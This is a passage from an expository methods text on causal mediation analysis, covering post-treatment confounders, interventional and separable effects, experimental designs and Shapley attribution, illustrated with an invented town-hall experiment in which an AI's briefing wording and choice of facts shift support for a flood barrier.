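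An analyst who ignored the tax discussion would compare panels that had the same briefing but differed in whether anyone proposed flood doors. The panels with a proposal had also discussed taxes more often, so the regression's estimate of the proposal's effect would include some of the negative effect of discussing taxes. The estimate would be −14.2 points instead of −10.

Adjusting for the tax discussion as if it were a background characteristic also fails, because the analyst would then compare only panels that had the same morning conversation. Among those panels, the briefing makes no difference to how often anyone proposes flood doors, so the indirect effect would appear to be zero.

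| Analysis | Effect through the proposal | Remaining effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Ignores the tax discussion | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Treats it as a background characteristic | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same dilemma in a medical study. Ignoring the confounder biases the comparison, but conditioning on it removes part of the treatment's effect.

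Here the analyst could get the right answer by adjusting for the tax discussion when estimating the proposal's effect on support, but not when estimating the briefing's effect on the proposal. That gives −10 × −0.2 = 2 points. This method works because the effects in this example add up. It could fail if a proposal for flood doors reduced support for the barrier more in panels that were already worried about taxes.

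### Three framing experiments with related mediators

The three framing experiments that Imai and Yamamoto reanalysed each had two mediators, and in each case one could plausibly have affected the other. Druckman and Nelson (2003) gave 261 people a newspaper article that emphasised either the good or the bad consequences of a proposed reform of election campaign finance. They wanted to know whether the article changed support for the reform by changing how important free speech seemed, and they also measured what people believed the reform would do. Slothuus (2008) ran a similar experiment with 408 students and an article about a welfare reform. Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008) gave 354 adults a news story about immigration that varied in tone and in the ethnicity of the immigrant it featured. The main mediator was anxiety, and the other was how much harm people expected from more immigration.

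Imai and Yamamoto first estimated the indirect effects under the usual assumption that the two mediators did not affect each other. The outcome scales differ between the experiments, so only the shares are comparable.

| Experiment | Main mediator | Total effect | Indirect effect through it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Druckman and Nelson | Importance of free speech | 0.969 | 0.286 | 29.5% |
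| Slothuus | Importance of the issue | 1.064 | 0.230 | 21.6% |
| Brader and colleagues | Anxiety | 0.423 | 0.216 | 51.1% |

Imai and Yamamoto's slides give the first share as 28.6%, but 0.286 divided by 0.969 is 29.5%. The 28.6% may be the estimate of 0.286 written as a percentage. The estimate is too imprecise for the difference to matter, since its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 0.625.

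A hidden cause could also account for the result. In the sensitivity analysis, the estimate for Druckman and Nelson falls to zero at an error correlation of −0.43. A hidden cause would produce that correlation if it explained about 28% of the total variation in both the mediator and the outcome and pushed the two in opposite directions. General distrust of government regulation might do this by making people care more about free speech and like the reform less.

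The error-correlation method covers only causes that precede the treatment, but beliefs about the reform come after it. If the article convinces someone that the reform would restrict political advertising, that belief may lead them both to care more about free speech and to oppose the reform. One way to look for such a link is to check whether the mediators are associated among people who read the same version of the article. In all three experiments the two mediators were related, with coefficients of −0.23 for Druckman and Nelson, 0.350 for Slothuus and 1.016 for Brader and colleagues. These sizes depend on the scales of the questions, so the largest coefficient isn't necessarily the strongest relationship.

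Researchers often try to handle two mediators by putting both in the outcome regression and multiplying the coefficients along each path. Imai and Yamamoto show that this standard approach "does not address multiple mechanisms at all", because it is valid only if the mechanisms are independent, and in that case analysing each mediator in a separate regression would also give a valid answer.

### Why "no interaction" must hold for each person

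Imai and Yamamoto replace independence with two other assumptions. Here $W$ is the earlier mediator, such as a belief, and $M$ is the later one, such as perceived importance. The first assumption, a weaker form of sequential ignorability, is that $M$ is as good as randomly assigned among people with the same treatment, background and $W$. This allows researchers to adjust for a measured post-treatment confounder. Randomising $M$ would make this assumption true.

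This isn't enough to recover the indirect effect. James Robins showed in 2003 that researchers can recover it if they add that the treatment and the mediator don't interact:

$$Y_i(1,m,W_i(1)) - Y_i(0,m,W_i(0)) = Y_i(1,m',W_i(1)) - Y_i(0,m',W_i(0))$$

Each side is the effect of the treatment on person $i$ when the researcher fixes the later mediator $M$, at $m$ on the left and at $m'$ on the right, and lets the earlier mediator $W$ respond to the treatment. If the two sides are equal for every pair of values, each person has a single direct effect that doesn't depend on $M$. The researcher can then estimate the average direct effect by holding $M$ at any convenient value, and subtract it from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

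This assumption is demanding because the subscript $i$ means the equation has to hold for each person or panel, not just on average. Suppose half of the flood panels come from the riverside and half from higher ground, and nobody has recorded which. $M$ is whether someone proposes flood doors.

| Panels | Direct effect if someone proposes flood doors | Direct effect if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
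| Riverside | 10 points | 0 points |
| Higher ground | 0 points | 10 points |
| Average | 5 points | 5 points |

On average there is no interaction, and an experiment that fixed $M$ would find a direct effect of 5 points at either value of $M$. Suppose that with the staff's briefing, someone would propose flood doors in every riverside panel and in no panel from higher ground. The direct effect in real conversations is then 10 points in every panel. If the total effect is 12 points, the town would report an indirect effect of 12 − 5 = 7 points, when the right number is 2. If the proposal came up only in panels from higher ground, the direct effect in real conversations would be 0, and the town would understate the indirect effect by 5 points.

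Imai and Yamamoto describe a population of four types in which multiplying average effects gives the wrong indirect effect, as it did for the panels whose flood stories lowered support. The treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average, and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average. Their product is 0.04, but the true indirect effect is −0.2.

| Share of people | Mediator with treatment | Mediator without | Outcome if mediator = 1 | Outcome if mediator = 0 | Indirect effect |
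|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mediator helps only people for whom the treatment doesn't change the mediator. The slides attribute the failure to an interaction between treatment and mediator. That seems wrong, because in this table the mediator has the same effect on each person with or without the treatment. Robins's assumption therefore holds. The treatment also has no direct effect on anyone, so subtracting zero from the total effect of −0.2 gives the correct indirect effect.

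### What remained of the estimates

Imai and Yamamoto consider the no-interaction assumption too strong for most applications. In a framing experiment it would mean that caring about free speech affects a person's opinion equally whichever article that person has read. They therefore allow an interaction but assume that it is the same size for everyone:

$$Y_i(1,m,W_i(1)) - Y_i(0,m,W_i(0)) = B_i + Cm$$

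$B_i$ can differ between people, but $C$ is the same for everyone. The average direct effect therefore depends only on $C$ and the averages of $B_i$ and the mediator, all of which the researcher can estimate under the weaker ignorability assumption.

For Druckman and Nelson, the indirect effect estimated this way was similar to the earlier one. Its 90% interval widened slightly, to between −0.021 and 0.648, so the effect is no longer significant at that level. This loss of significance matters little, because the lower end of the interval moved by less than 0.05, from just above zero to just below it.

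Their second sensitivity analysis is more informative. It lets $C$ vary from person to person with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in the direct effect is then

$$\rho\,\sigma\,\mathrm{SD}(M)$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between a person's mediator and that person's interaction. In the riverside example, the interaction is +10 points in half of the panels and −10 in the other half, so $\sigma$ is 10. The standard deviation of $M$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 1, which gives the error of 5 points. The data contain no information about $\rho$ or $\sigma$. Imai and Yamamoto find $\rho$ hard to interpret, so they let it take any value from −1 to 1 and report the range of possible indirect effects for each $\sigma$.

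For Druckman and Nelson, the range first reaches zero when $\sigma$ is 0.195, about half of the largest value the data allow. At that point, differences between people in the interaction would explain 15.9% of the variation in support for the reform. That seems a lot for one interaction, so the estimate is not extremely sensitive to these differences, although it was barely distinguishable from zero to begin with.

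### Which paths can an experiment separate?

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when a better experiment would make these assumptions unnecessary. A path-specific effect is the effect a treatment has along chosen causal paths while the other paths stay as they would have been without the treatment.

A diagram of the flood discussion would have three arrows. One runs from the briefing to the tax discussion, a second from the tax discussion directly to the vote, and a third from the tax discussion to the vote through the flood-door proposal. To isolate the effect through the proposal, the town has to let the omission change the tax discussion along the third arrow but not along the second, so the same conversation would have to both change and stay the same.

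Avin and colleagues prove that no set of experiments can determine the path-specific effect when this pattern occurs. The pattern requires a variable with an open path leading to it from the treatment, and both an open path and a blocked path from it to the outcome. Miles mentions that such a variable is called a "recanting witness", after someone who testifies to one thing and then takes it back. If no variable fits the pattern, experiments can determine the effect, provided that the variables have no hidden common causes.

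In their medical example, AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches don't. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only as many antibiotics as they would have taken without it. No experiment can answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. An experiment can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

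Two invented towns illustrate the problem. In both, 80% of panels discuss taxes if the briefing includes the maintenance cost, and 40% do if it doesn't. Here, proposing flood doors lowers support by 20 points in panels that have discussed taxes and has no effect in the others. In the first town, leaving out the cost prevents a tax discussion in 40 of every 100 panels and never causes one. In the second, it prevents a discussion in 60 of every 100 panels but causes one in 20 others, perhaps because residents notice that a figure is missing.

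Suppose the proposal responds to the omission while everything else, including whether the panel discusses the tax, stays as it was with the staff's briefing. In each panel where the omission prevents a tax discussion, the chance of a proposal falls from 70% to 20%, which raises expected support by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. The average effect is 4 points in the first town and 6 in the second. The 20 panels where the omission starts a discussion don't contribute, because they had no discussion with the staff's briefing and the proposal has no effect without one. Every experiment the towns could run would still give both the same averages, because telling the towns apart would require seeing the same panel under both briefings.

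If the effects add together, as in the first version of the example, the answer is 2 points in both towns. So the town can get an estimate by assuming no interaction, but the estimate then depends on that assumption as well as on the experiment.

The town can still answer coarser questions. Avin and colleagues show that every path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the treatment. The town could block the arrow from the briefing to the tax discussion. This would separate the effect that passes through that discussion, including any part that continues through the proposal, from the rest. With the additive numbers, the effect through the discussion is 6 points and the rest is 2 points.

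Combining mediators also helps when they don't affect each other but share a hidden cause, the case that Jérolon, Baglietto and colleagues (2018) consider in *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related*. For example, a panel with an accountant on it might be more likely both to discuss taxes and to propose flood doors. By treating the mediators as a single bundle, researchers can estimate the joint indirect effect and the direct effect without knowing the hidden cause. To estimate each mediator's separate effect, Jérolon and colleagues also assume that the mediators have the same correlation whether both respond to the same briefing or each responds to a different one. Nobody can check this assumption, because no panel ever has two mediators that respond to different briefings. Jérolon and colleagues applied the method to hormone replacement treatment and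 breast cancer risk, with two measures of breast tissue and body mass index as the mediators.

The three coefficients that Imai and Yamamoto found linking beliefs and importance are evidence against independent mechanisms, but they don't show whether beliefs changed importance, importance changed beliefs or a third factor changed both.

### Interventional effects

Another way around the problem is to ask a different question. The natural indirect effect gives each panel the afternoon conversation that this same panel would have had after the other briefing. An interventional effect gives it one drawn at random from the conversations of comparable panels. According to Miles, the most widely used version comes from VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins (2014). Let $G(t)$ be a random draw from the values that the mediator takes under briefing $t$ among panels with the same measured background.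 Then

$$\text{indirect} = E[Y(1,G(1))] - E[Y(1,G(0))] \qquad \text{direct} = E[Y(1,G(0))] - E[Y(0,G(0))]$$

In the flood example, every panel would get the briefing without the maintenance cost, and a lottery would decide whether anyone proposes flood doors. The indirect effect is the difference in mean support between a lottery with a 40% chance of a proposal and one with a 60% chance. With the additive numbers, this is 2 points, the same as the natural indirect effect.

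The lottery requires only the overall frequencies, so the town can estimate interventional effects without knowing which panels would have behaved differently under the other briefing, even though the tax discussion is a post-treatment confounder. The town must still measure the tax discussion, and no hidden cause may affect both the proposal and the vote. In both invented towns, an interventional effect that holds the staff's briefing fixed is 0.8 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. The effects through the proposal, which the town first wanted to know, were 4 and 6 points, but the data can't provide them.

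Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017) extended the approach to several mediators. They defined a separate interventional effect for each mediator, plus an effect due to the mediators' dependence on each other. The researcher doesn't have to know which mediator came first. For the additive flood numbers, the effect through the tax discussion is 4 points, the effect through the proposal is 2, the effect due to their dependence is zero, and the direct effect is 2.

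Miles illustrates the random draw with HIV patients in Nigeria who took one of two drug combinations. The mediator was how reliably they took their pills over six months, in three bands divided at 80% and 95%, and the outcome was whether the virus was still poorly controlled after a year. The natural indirect effect is how the outcome would change for patients on one combination if each took those pills as reliably as they would have taken the other. In the interventional version, each patient's reliability is drawn at random from other patients, so someone who would never miss a dose of either combination may have to miss some.

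### Can the effect be non-zero when nobody is affected?

Miles objects that, because of this draw, interventional indirect effects can be nonzero even when no individual is affected through the mediator. He proposes the sharp null criterion, which requires any measure of mediation to be zero in that case.

For example, suppose half of the flood panels have made up their minds by lunch, and nothing recorded before the briefing predicts which. In those panels, leaving out the maintenance cost lowers the chance of a flood-door proposal from 80% to 40%, but a proposal wouldn't change anyone's vote. In the other half, a proposal lowers support by 20 points, but the briefing doesn't affect which panels hear one, and 40% do either way. The omission therefore changes no votes through the proposal, because it affects proposals only in panels where they wouldn't change the vote.

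Across all panels, however, the omission lowers the frequency of proposals from 60% to 40%. The lottery applies these overall frequencies to every panel, including those still open to persuasion. Support in those panels rises by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, so the average interventional indirect effect is 2 points.

The interventional direct and indirect effects also do not add up to the ordinary total effect. If the omission raises support by 6 points for other reasons, the total effect is 6 points, but the interventional direct effect is 6 and the indirect effect is 2. They sum to 8, which is the total effect that would occur if a lottery decided the proposals under both briefings. A channel share calculated from these numbers would attribute a quarter of the influence to a channel that affected nobody.

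If the town had recorded before the briefing which panels make up their minds early, it could run separate lotteries for those panels and the rest, and the false effect would disappear. Miles also examines extra assumptions that would make the interventional effect pass his test. Under most of them, researchers could also estimate the natural indirect effect, so the interventional effect would have no clear advantage.

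One reply is to keep the interventional effect and stop calling it mediation. Miles discusses other causal interpretations of it. The lottery resembles something a town could do, such as having facilitators ask about alternatives to the barrier in a fixed proportion of sessions, although a proposal that a facilitator prompts may be less persuasive than one a neighbour thinks of unprompted. A town deciding whether to do this doesn't need to know how the omission worked.

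*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts Miles's objection and changes the intervention. Interventional effects set the mediator itself to a random value. The paper instead defines effects by altering the information that passes from one variable to the next, and argues that this overcomes the problems with interventional effects. A town would need a measure like this to claim that the AI's omission changed votes by keeping flood doors off the agenda, because an interventional effect can be positive even if the omission changed no votes that way.

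## Which experiments need weaker assumptions?

Mediation analysis usually starts from an experiment that randomizes only the briefing, and relies on assumptions for the rest. A better experiment can replace some of those assumptions. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) considers the usual experiment when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables. If the researcher assumes nothing beyond random assignment, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, so the researcher can't tell whether the effect through the mediator is positive or negative. The paper therefore proposes designs that also intervene on the mediator.

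### The parallel design

In the flood-story example, the AI's wording raised support by 12 points, partly by prompting someone to describe having been flooded. In a parallel design, the town randomly divides its panels into two sets. In the undisturbed panels, it randomizes only the wording, then records whether anyone tells a story and how the panel votes. In the staged panels, it also randomizes the story by having a facilitator either ask a member to describe a flood or ask everyone to leave personal experiences out.

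The undisturbed panels give the total effect, 12 points. The staged panels give the controlled direct effects, which are 0 points if nobody tells a story and 10 if someone always does. Imai and colleagues subtract the average controlled direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect. This requires Robins's assumption that, for each panel, the wording has the same direct effect whether or not someone tells a story.

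That assumption fails here, so the estimate depends on how often the facilitators stage a story. If they stage one in half of the staged panels, the average direct effect is 5 points and the estimated indirect effect is 7. If they stage one in nine out of ten, the estimated indirect effect drops to 3. The correct indirect effect is 5 points with the staff's wording and 10 with the AI's. The town would at least notice the problem, because direct effects of 0 and 10 points are plainly different. Equal averages would be less conclusive, as in the riverside example.

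Without the assumption, the design gives only a range. Imai and colleagues calculated such ranges for a simulated population that matched results from Brader and colleagues' experiment on anxiety and opposition to immigration. The figures are in percentage points and ignore sampling error.

| Design | Indirect effect with the negative story about a Latino immigrant | Indirect effect with the other stories |
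|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30 | −5 |
| Only the story randomized | −18 to 83 | −64 to 36 |
| Parallel | 9 to 69 | −36 to 36 |
| Parallel encouragement | 3 to 72 | −40 to 36 |

The parallel design establishes that the effect in the middle column is positive, but leaves a range 60 points wide.

Even the range depends on the consistency assumption that a staged story has the same effect as a spontaneous one. Imai and colleagues discuss a laboratory experiment where the equivalent assumption is fairly believable. Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the brain while people accepted or rejected offers to split some money. Everyone wore the same apparatus, and nobody knew whether it was active. (The no-interaction assumption still looked doubtful, because the pulses affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones.) Panel members, by contrast,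 can hear the facilitator asking for a story. And if nobody on a panel has ever been flooded, the facilitator can't get a genuine story.

In the published discussion of the paper, Guanglei Hong suggests a version of the experiment that doesn't need the no-interaction assumption. The town would use the undisturbed panels to predict how often a panel with given characteristics tells a story after each wording, then stage stories with those probabilities. This runs the lottery that defines the interventional effects. The result is an interventional effect rather than a natural one unless the recorded characteristics capture everything that links a panel's stories to its votes.

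### Encouragement instead of assignment

Experimenters cannot assign people a level of anxiety, and forcing a conversation makes the consistency assumption less believable. The parallel encouragement design instead uses a nudge that members can ignore. In the staged panels, the wording is chosen by lot, and so is whether the facilitator asks "Has anyone here been flooded?", suggests keeping to the figures, or does neither.

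The town now has to assume that the nudge affects votes only by changing whether someone tells a story, and that it never backfires, for instance by silencing a member who would have spoken unprompted. Under these assumptions the design gives a range for all panels, and usually a more useful one for compliers, the panels whose behaviour the nudge changes. In the simulation, the range for compliers with the negative story was 9 to 69 points, and the true value was 39. However, the town can't tell which panels are compliers. Carlo Berzuini, another discussant, adds that a person who responds to a nudge today might not respond tomorrow, in which case the compliers aren't a stable group.

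Both assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. Psychologists sometimes try to raise anxiety by having people write about an event that made them anxious, but some people feel less anxious after writing about it. In a town hall, the facilitator's question might lead people to think that flood damage is what matters, and so raise support even if nobody answers it.

Imai and colleagues describe a real application by Lucia Del Carpio, who told residents how many of their neighbours paid property tax, which raised payment by about 20 percentage points. The information might have worked by changing beliefs about enforcement, so she used separate information about the enforcement rate to shift those beliefs. The estimated direct effect remained large, and she attributed it to a social norm. The direct effect would also include anything else the neighbours' behaviour conveyed, such as whether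 the tax seemed fair.

### The crossover design

A crossover design comes closest to observing the combination that the natural indirect effect requires. Each panel meets twice. In round one, the town randomizes the wording and records whether anyone tells a story. In round two, the panel gets the other wording, and the facilitator keeps the mediator as it was in round one, arranging a story if someone told one and preventing one if nobody did.

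In the invented numbers, panels that start with the AI's wording average 60% support in round one. Panels that start with the staff's wording average 50% in round two, when they get the AI's wording but the frequency of stories stays the same as in round one. The 10-point difference is the correct indirect effect with the AI's wording, and calculating it requires no assumption about interactions.

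The two-round design does require that round one have no influence on round two, and people who have spent a day arguing and voting are unlikely to start afresh. Suppose that support in round two ends up halfway between the panel's earlier vote and the vote that a fresh panel would have cast. The estimated indirect effect would then be 11 points instead of 10 with the AI's wording, and 8.5 instead of 5 with the staff's wording.

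The town could check for carry-over by leaving some panels alone in round two and comparing them with round-one panels that had the same wording. A long gap between rounds might reduce carry-over. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2010) asked Americans about either high-skilled or low-skilled immigrants, then asked about the other group two weeks later, and found little carry-over. But their survey respondents didn't have to defend a position in front of neighbours.

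Imai and colleagues' best example is a proposal to send a black job applicant's real CV to one employer and the same CV with a white-sounding name to another, chosen at random. This avoids carry-over because neither employer sees both versions. A town can't transfer a conversation from one panel to another so easily. It could play a recording of one panel's discussion to a second panel, but the second panel would then be listening instead of talking. Fabrizia Mealli, who opened the discussion of the paper, found the designs most convincing in cases like the CVs, where the manipulation doesn't involve people directly.

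### What disappears when the town fixes the mediator?

The parallel design measures the total effect and the controlled direct effects without any assumption about interactions. A researcher can stop there and report the difference, known as the eliminated effect. It is the part of the total effect that disappears when the researcher fixes the mediator at a value $m$:

$$\text{total effect} - \text{controlled direct effect}(m) = \text{natural indirect effect} + \text{interaction term}(m)$$

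The interaction term is the natural direct effect minus the controlled direct effect at $m$. In the flood-story example, with the AI's wording held fixed for the indirect effect, the numbers are:

| Mediator fixed at | Total effect | Controlled direct effect | Eliminated effect | Indirect effect | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells a story | 12 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Someone always does | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

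The experiment measures the total effect, the controlled direct effect and the difference between them (the eliminated effect), but it can't divide that difference between the last two columns. A large eliminated effect is evidence that stories play some part in the wording's effect, through mediation, interaction or both. A small one is harder to interpret because mediation and interaction can offset each other. In the bottom row, stories mediate 10 points of the effect, but an interaction of −8 reduces the eliminated effect to 2.

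Survey researchers often fix a mediator by giving people information. Tomz and Weeks (2013) found that Americans were less willing to support a strike on a country developing nuclear weapons if it was a democracy. Using mediation analysis, they attributed part of this effect to democracies seeming less threatening, but they had only measured perceived threat, not manipulated it. In June 2016, other political scientists repeated the experiment online with 1,247 people. Half read the original descriptions. The rest also read that the country wanted nuclear weapons for a conflict with another country in its region.

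With the original descriptions, people were again less willing to attack a democracy, although the difference was not statistically significant. With the added sentence, the effect of democracy was more than twice as large and statistically significant. Holding the threat fixed therefore increased the effect instead of removing part of it.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the mediation analysis. People who read about a non-democracy without the extra sentence may have pictured North Korea, and if the threat seems that great, the type of government may matter less. This interaction could outweigh a real indirect effect in the opposite direction. Alternatively, the original mediation estimate may have been biased, for example because anxious people both perceived more threat and favoured a strike. The new experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

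The flood town could use this method to study the belief that the engineers favour the barrier. It would add a sentence to some briefings of each wording, stating that the engineers make no recommendation. If the sentence worked only by changing that belief, the eliminated effect would understate the belief's role, because some residents may not believe the sentence. But the effect of the sentence may be more useful to know than the effect of the belief if the town is considering adding the sentence to every briefing.

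### Splitting the treatment into components

All of these designs need some control over what happens in the room. Separable effects avoid this by dividing the treatment, as with nicotine-free cigarettes. According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Robins and Richardson introduced the idea in 2010, and Stensrud and co-authors extended it to settings such as competing events, where one event (death from another cause, say) prevents the one under study. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) points out that these effects don't require the researcher to specify any intervention on the mediator.

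This approach suits an AI's output unusually well because a program can write up the facts from one condition in the wording of another. The factorial experiment already included such mixed briefings, so it measures the effects of the selection of facts and the wording directly.

A claim about a mediator needs more. Suppose the AI's wording in the flood-story example had two parts, the number of homes that would flood and an invitation to talk about past floods. The town has tested only the complete AI and staff versions, and wants to predict support for a briefing with the AI's number but no invitation. If $M$ is whether someone tells a story and $T$ is the version, the prediction is

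$$\sum_m E[Y \mid M=m,\, T=1]\; P(M=m \mid T=0) = 0.8 \times 46 + 0.2 \times 66 = 50\%$$

The natural effects used the same 50%. Robins and colleagues show that when both approaches can identify an effect, they use the same formula. But the result is now a forecast, which the town can test by writing this briefing, giving it to new panels and checking whether they average 50%.

The forecast depends on several conditions:

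- Putting the two parts back together must reproduce the original briefing's effects. An AI that picks the facts and then writes them up in a separate step might produce a different text from one that does both at once.
- The invitation must affect votes only by getting someone to tell a story, and the number must not affect whether anyone does.
- No hidden cause, such as past experience of floods, may affect both stories and votes.

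The statistical requirement behind the last two is called the dismissible components condition. It requires that the number not change how often panels tell stories, and that the invitation not change average support among panels with the same number and the same value of the mediator. A hidden cause is less of an obstacle here than in ordinary mediation analysis. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that a hidden cause prevents researchers from estimating the effects from data where the components always occur together. But if the town assigns the components separately, it can measure their effects directly.

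Some treatments can't be usefully divided into components. The same paper discusses knee surgery, with walking speed as the mediator. The artificial knee and the surgeon's skill are clearly different components, but both probably affect walking speed, much as a briefing's wording and its omissions can both affect worry.

### When the AI adapts to the conversation

Recombining facts and wording is straightforward if the town prepares every text before the meeting. But an AI that answers questions chooses its facts in response to what members have just said, and they may have said it because of the AI's wording. "The AI's facts with the staff's wording" could then mean more than one thing. The town could reuse the facts that the AI gave another panel, but they wouldn't answer this panel's questions. Or the AI could choose facts live while a second program writes them in the staff's style, but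 the new wording would lead to different questions, and so to different facts.

The conversation has become a post-treatment confounder. *Randomized interventional effects in semicompeting risks* (2024) notes that when confounders change over time, identifying separable effects requires separating those confounders too, a condition called partial isolation. Roughly, each relevant part of the conversation would have to respond to only one component of the AI's output. A question such as "What would all that damage cost us?" may be a response to both the wording and the facts. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects don't capture the indirect effect when such confounders exist. In the discussion of Imai and colleagues' paper, Vanessa Didelez gives the example of a placebo trial, which separates a drug's active ingredient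 from patients' expectations unless side effects reveal who got the drug.

The town can still run an experiment if it defines the components as programs. It would randomly assign one program for choosing facts and one for wording them, and leave both running all day. The effect of changing the wording program would be well defined, but would include the influence of any facts that the new wording led members to ask for. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) develops a related approach for treatments that continue over time. It splits the treatment only at the start, then tracks whether the treatment follows the assigned protocol at each point. In the flood experiment, the town would check every answer against the assigned programs.

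### Randomizing each moment

Assigning a program for the whole day shows little about which moments matter. A micro-randomized trial randomizes what the system does each time it could intervene. Researchers developed the design mainly for health apps that decide several times a day whether to send a prompt. An AI in a meeting could likewise decide at random whether to make each possible contribution.

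Suppose every panel hears the engineers' estimate in the morning and the AI can repeat it at five later moments. Let $A_k$ be 1 if the AI repeats it at moment $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar A_{k-1}$ be the record of its earlier draws. $I_k$ is 1 if the AI is free to speak. Ten minutes after each moment, members privately rate their support from 0 to 100, and $Y_k$ is the panel's average. The effect of a reminder at moment $k$ is

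$$\beta_k = E\big[Y_k(\bar A_{k-1},1) - Y_k(\bar A_{k-1},0) \mid I_k = 1\big]$$

One panel's invented schedule might look like this, with a 50% chance of a reminder whenever the AI is free:

| Time | Is the AI free to speak? | Result of the draw | Average rating ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Yes | Reminder | 47 |
| 11:00 | Yes | No reminder | 46 |
| 13:00 | No, an expert is speaking | No draw | 48 |
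| 14:00 | Yes | Reminder | 50 |
| 15:00 | Yes | No reminder | 49 |

The town compares panels at the same moment, because other things happen during the day and we can't tell from the ratings in one column what the reminders did. If 240 panels meet and the AI is free in all of them at 14:00, about 120 get a reminder then and about 120 don't. Each panel contributes to several comparisons, so the analysis must account for correlation between its ratings.

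The average effect of a reminder at a given moment can depend on how many panels have already had one. Suppose a panel's first reminder raises its rating by 4 points and any later one raises it by 1, whatever the time. If the AI is always free to send a reminder and has a 50% chance of doing so at each moment, the effect at the first moment is 4 points. By the fifth and last moment, only one panel in sixteen has had no reminder, and the average effect is 1.2 points. The town might conclude that reminders work best in the morning, even though the time of day makes no difference. With a 10% chance at each moment, the effect at the fifth would be 3.0 points. Comparing only panels with no earlier reminder would remove this pattern, but with a 50% chance that leaves about 15 of the 240 panels at the last moment.

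The five effects also do not add up to an effect on the vote. A reminder's influence may fade by the afternoon or grow as members discuss it, and giving a rating five times may make people more committed to their position.

Reminders also differ from the first delivery of a fact, which can happen only once. To study first delivery, the town could withhold the engineers' estimate in the morning and have the AI deliver it at one of the five moments. If the AI has not yet delivered the estimate, it would do so with probability 1/5 at the first moment, then 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 at the later ones, which makes every delivery time equally likely. The town could then compare final votes between five groups of about 48 panels each, although order, delay and time for discussion would still change together.

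An AI might wait for a suitable opening, such as a member doubting that the barrier would work. The trial can randomize what the AI does at each opening, but the AI's earlier answers affect how many openings occur and who is still doubtful. Reminders could therefore seem more effective with one AI than with another only because the first AI's earlier answers had left more doubts.

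## Can each channel be given a share when the channels interact?

Average support was 40% with the staff's briefing and 70% with the AI's, so a council will probably ask how much of the 30-point difference came from each channel. That question would have one answer if the three effects simply added up, but in this experiment the AI's changes reinforce one another. The answer therefore depends on how the council chooses to divide the extra support that comes from combining the changes, and the data don't determine that choice.

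### Adding one change or undoing one

The town can measure each channel by making one of the AI's changes to the staff's briefing, or by undoing one in the AI's briefing.

| Channel | Added to the staff's briefing | Removed from the AI's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 44 − 40 = 4 | 70 − 54 = 16 |
| Selection | 48 − 40 = 8 | 70 − 46 = 24 |
| Timing | 42 − 40 = 2 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Sum | 14 | 50 |

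Neither column adds up to 30, but each has a practical use. If the staff write the briefings and one of them wants to borrow the AI's sentence about 300 flooded homes, the middle column gives the effect as 4 points. If the AI writes the briefings and an editor has time to correct one thing, the right-hand column shows the effect of each correction.

An editor with time for two corrections can't find their combined effect by adding the figures in that column. Restoring the maintenance cost lowers support from 70% to 46%, and neutral wording then lowers it by 4 more points, to 42%. If the editor starts with the wording, support falls by 16 points, to 54%, and restoring the cost then lowers it by another 12, to the same 42%.

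The columns disagree because some of the 30 points appear only when two or three changes occur together. When the estimate is given in the morning, the AI's wording alone raises support by 4 points and its omission alone by 8, but together they raise it by 20, which is 8 more than the sum of their separate effects. Combining omission with late timing adds an extra 4 points, and combining wording with late timing adds no extra points. Another 4 points appear only when all three changes are present. The three separate effects total 14 points, and adding the joint effects gives 14 + 8 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 30.

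The middle column leaves out the joint effects. The right-hand column counts them more than once, because undoing either change in a pair removes the pair's whole joint effect. It counts the 8 points twice, the first 4 points twice and the last 4 points three times, which adds 36 to the middle column's total of 14 and gives 50. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case. If a group produces something worth 1 together and nothing when anyone is missing, each member's departure removes the full 1, so the group doesn't produce enough to give every member the amount their departure would remove.

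### Shapley values

Their slides present a solution by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how the members of a group might divide what they produce together. For the flood briefings, the "members" are the three channels, and the product is the gain in support over the staff's briefing. The town imagines switching the channels on one at a time and credits each channel with the gain at its turn. The gains depend on the order, so the town averages them over all the possible orders:

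$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \big[v(S^R \cup i) - v(S^R)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of channels, $R$ is an order, $S^R$ is the set of channels switched on before channel $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the gain in support from a set of channels. Three channels can be switched on in six orders.

| Order | Framing | Selection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
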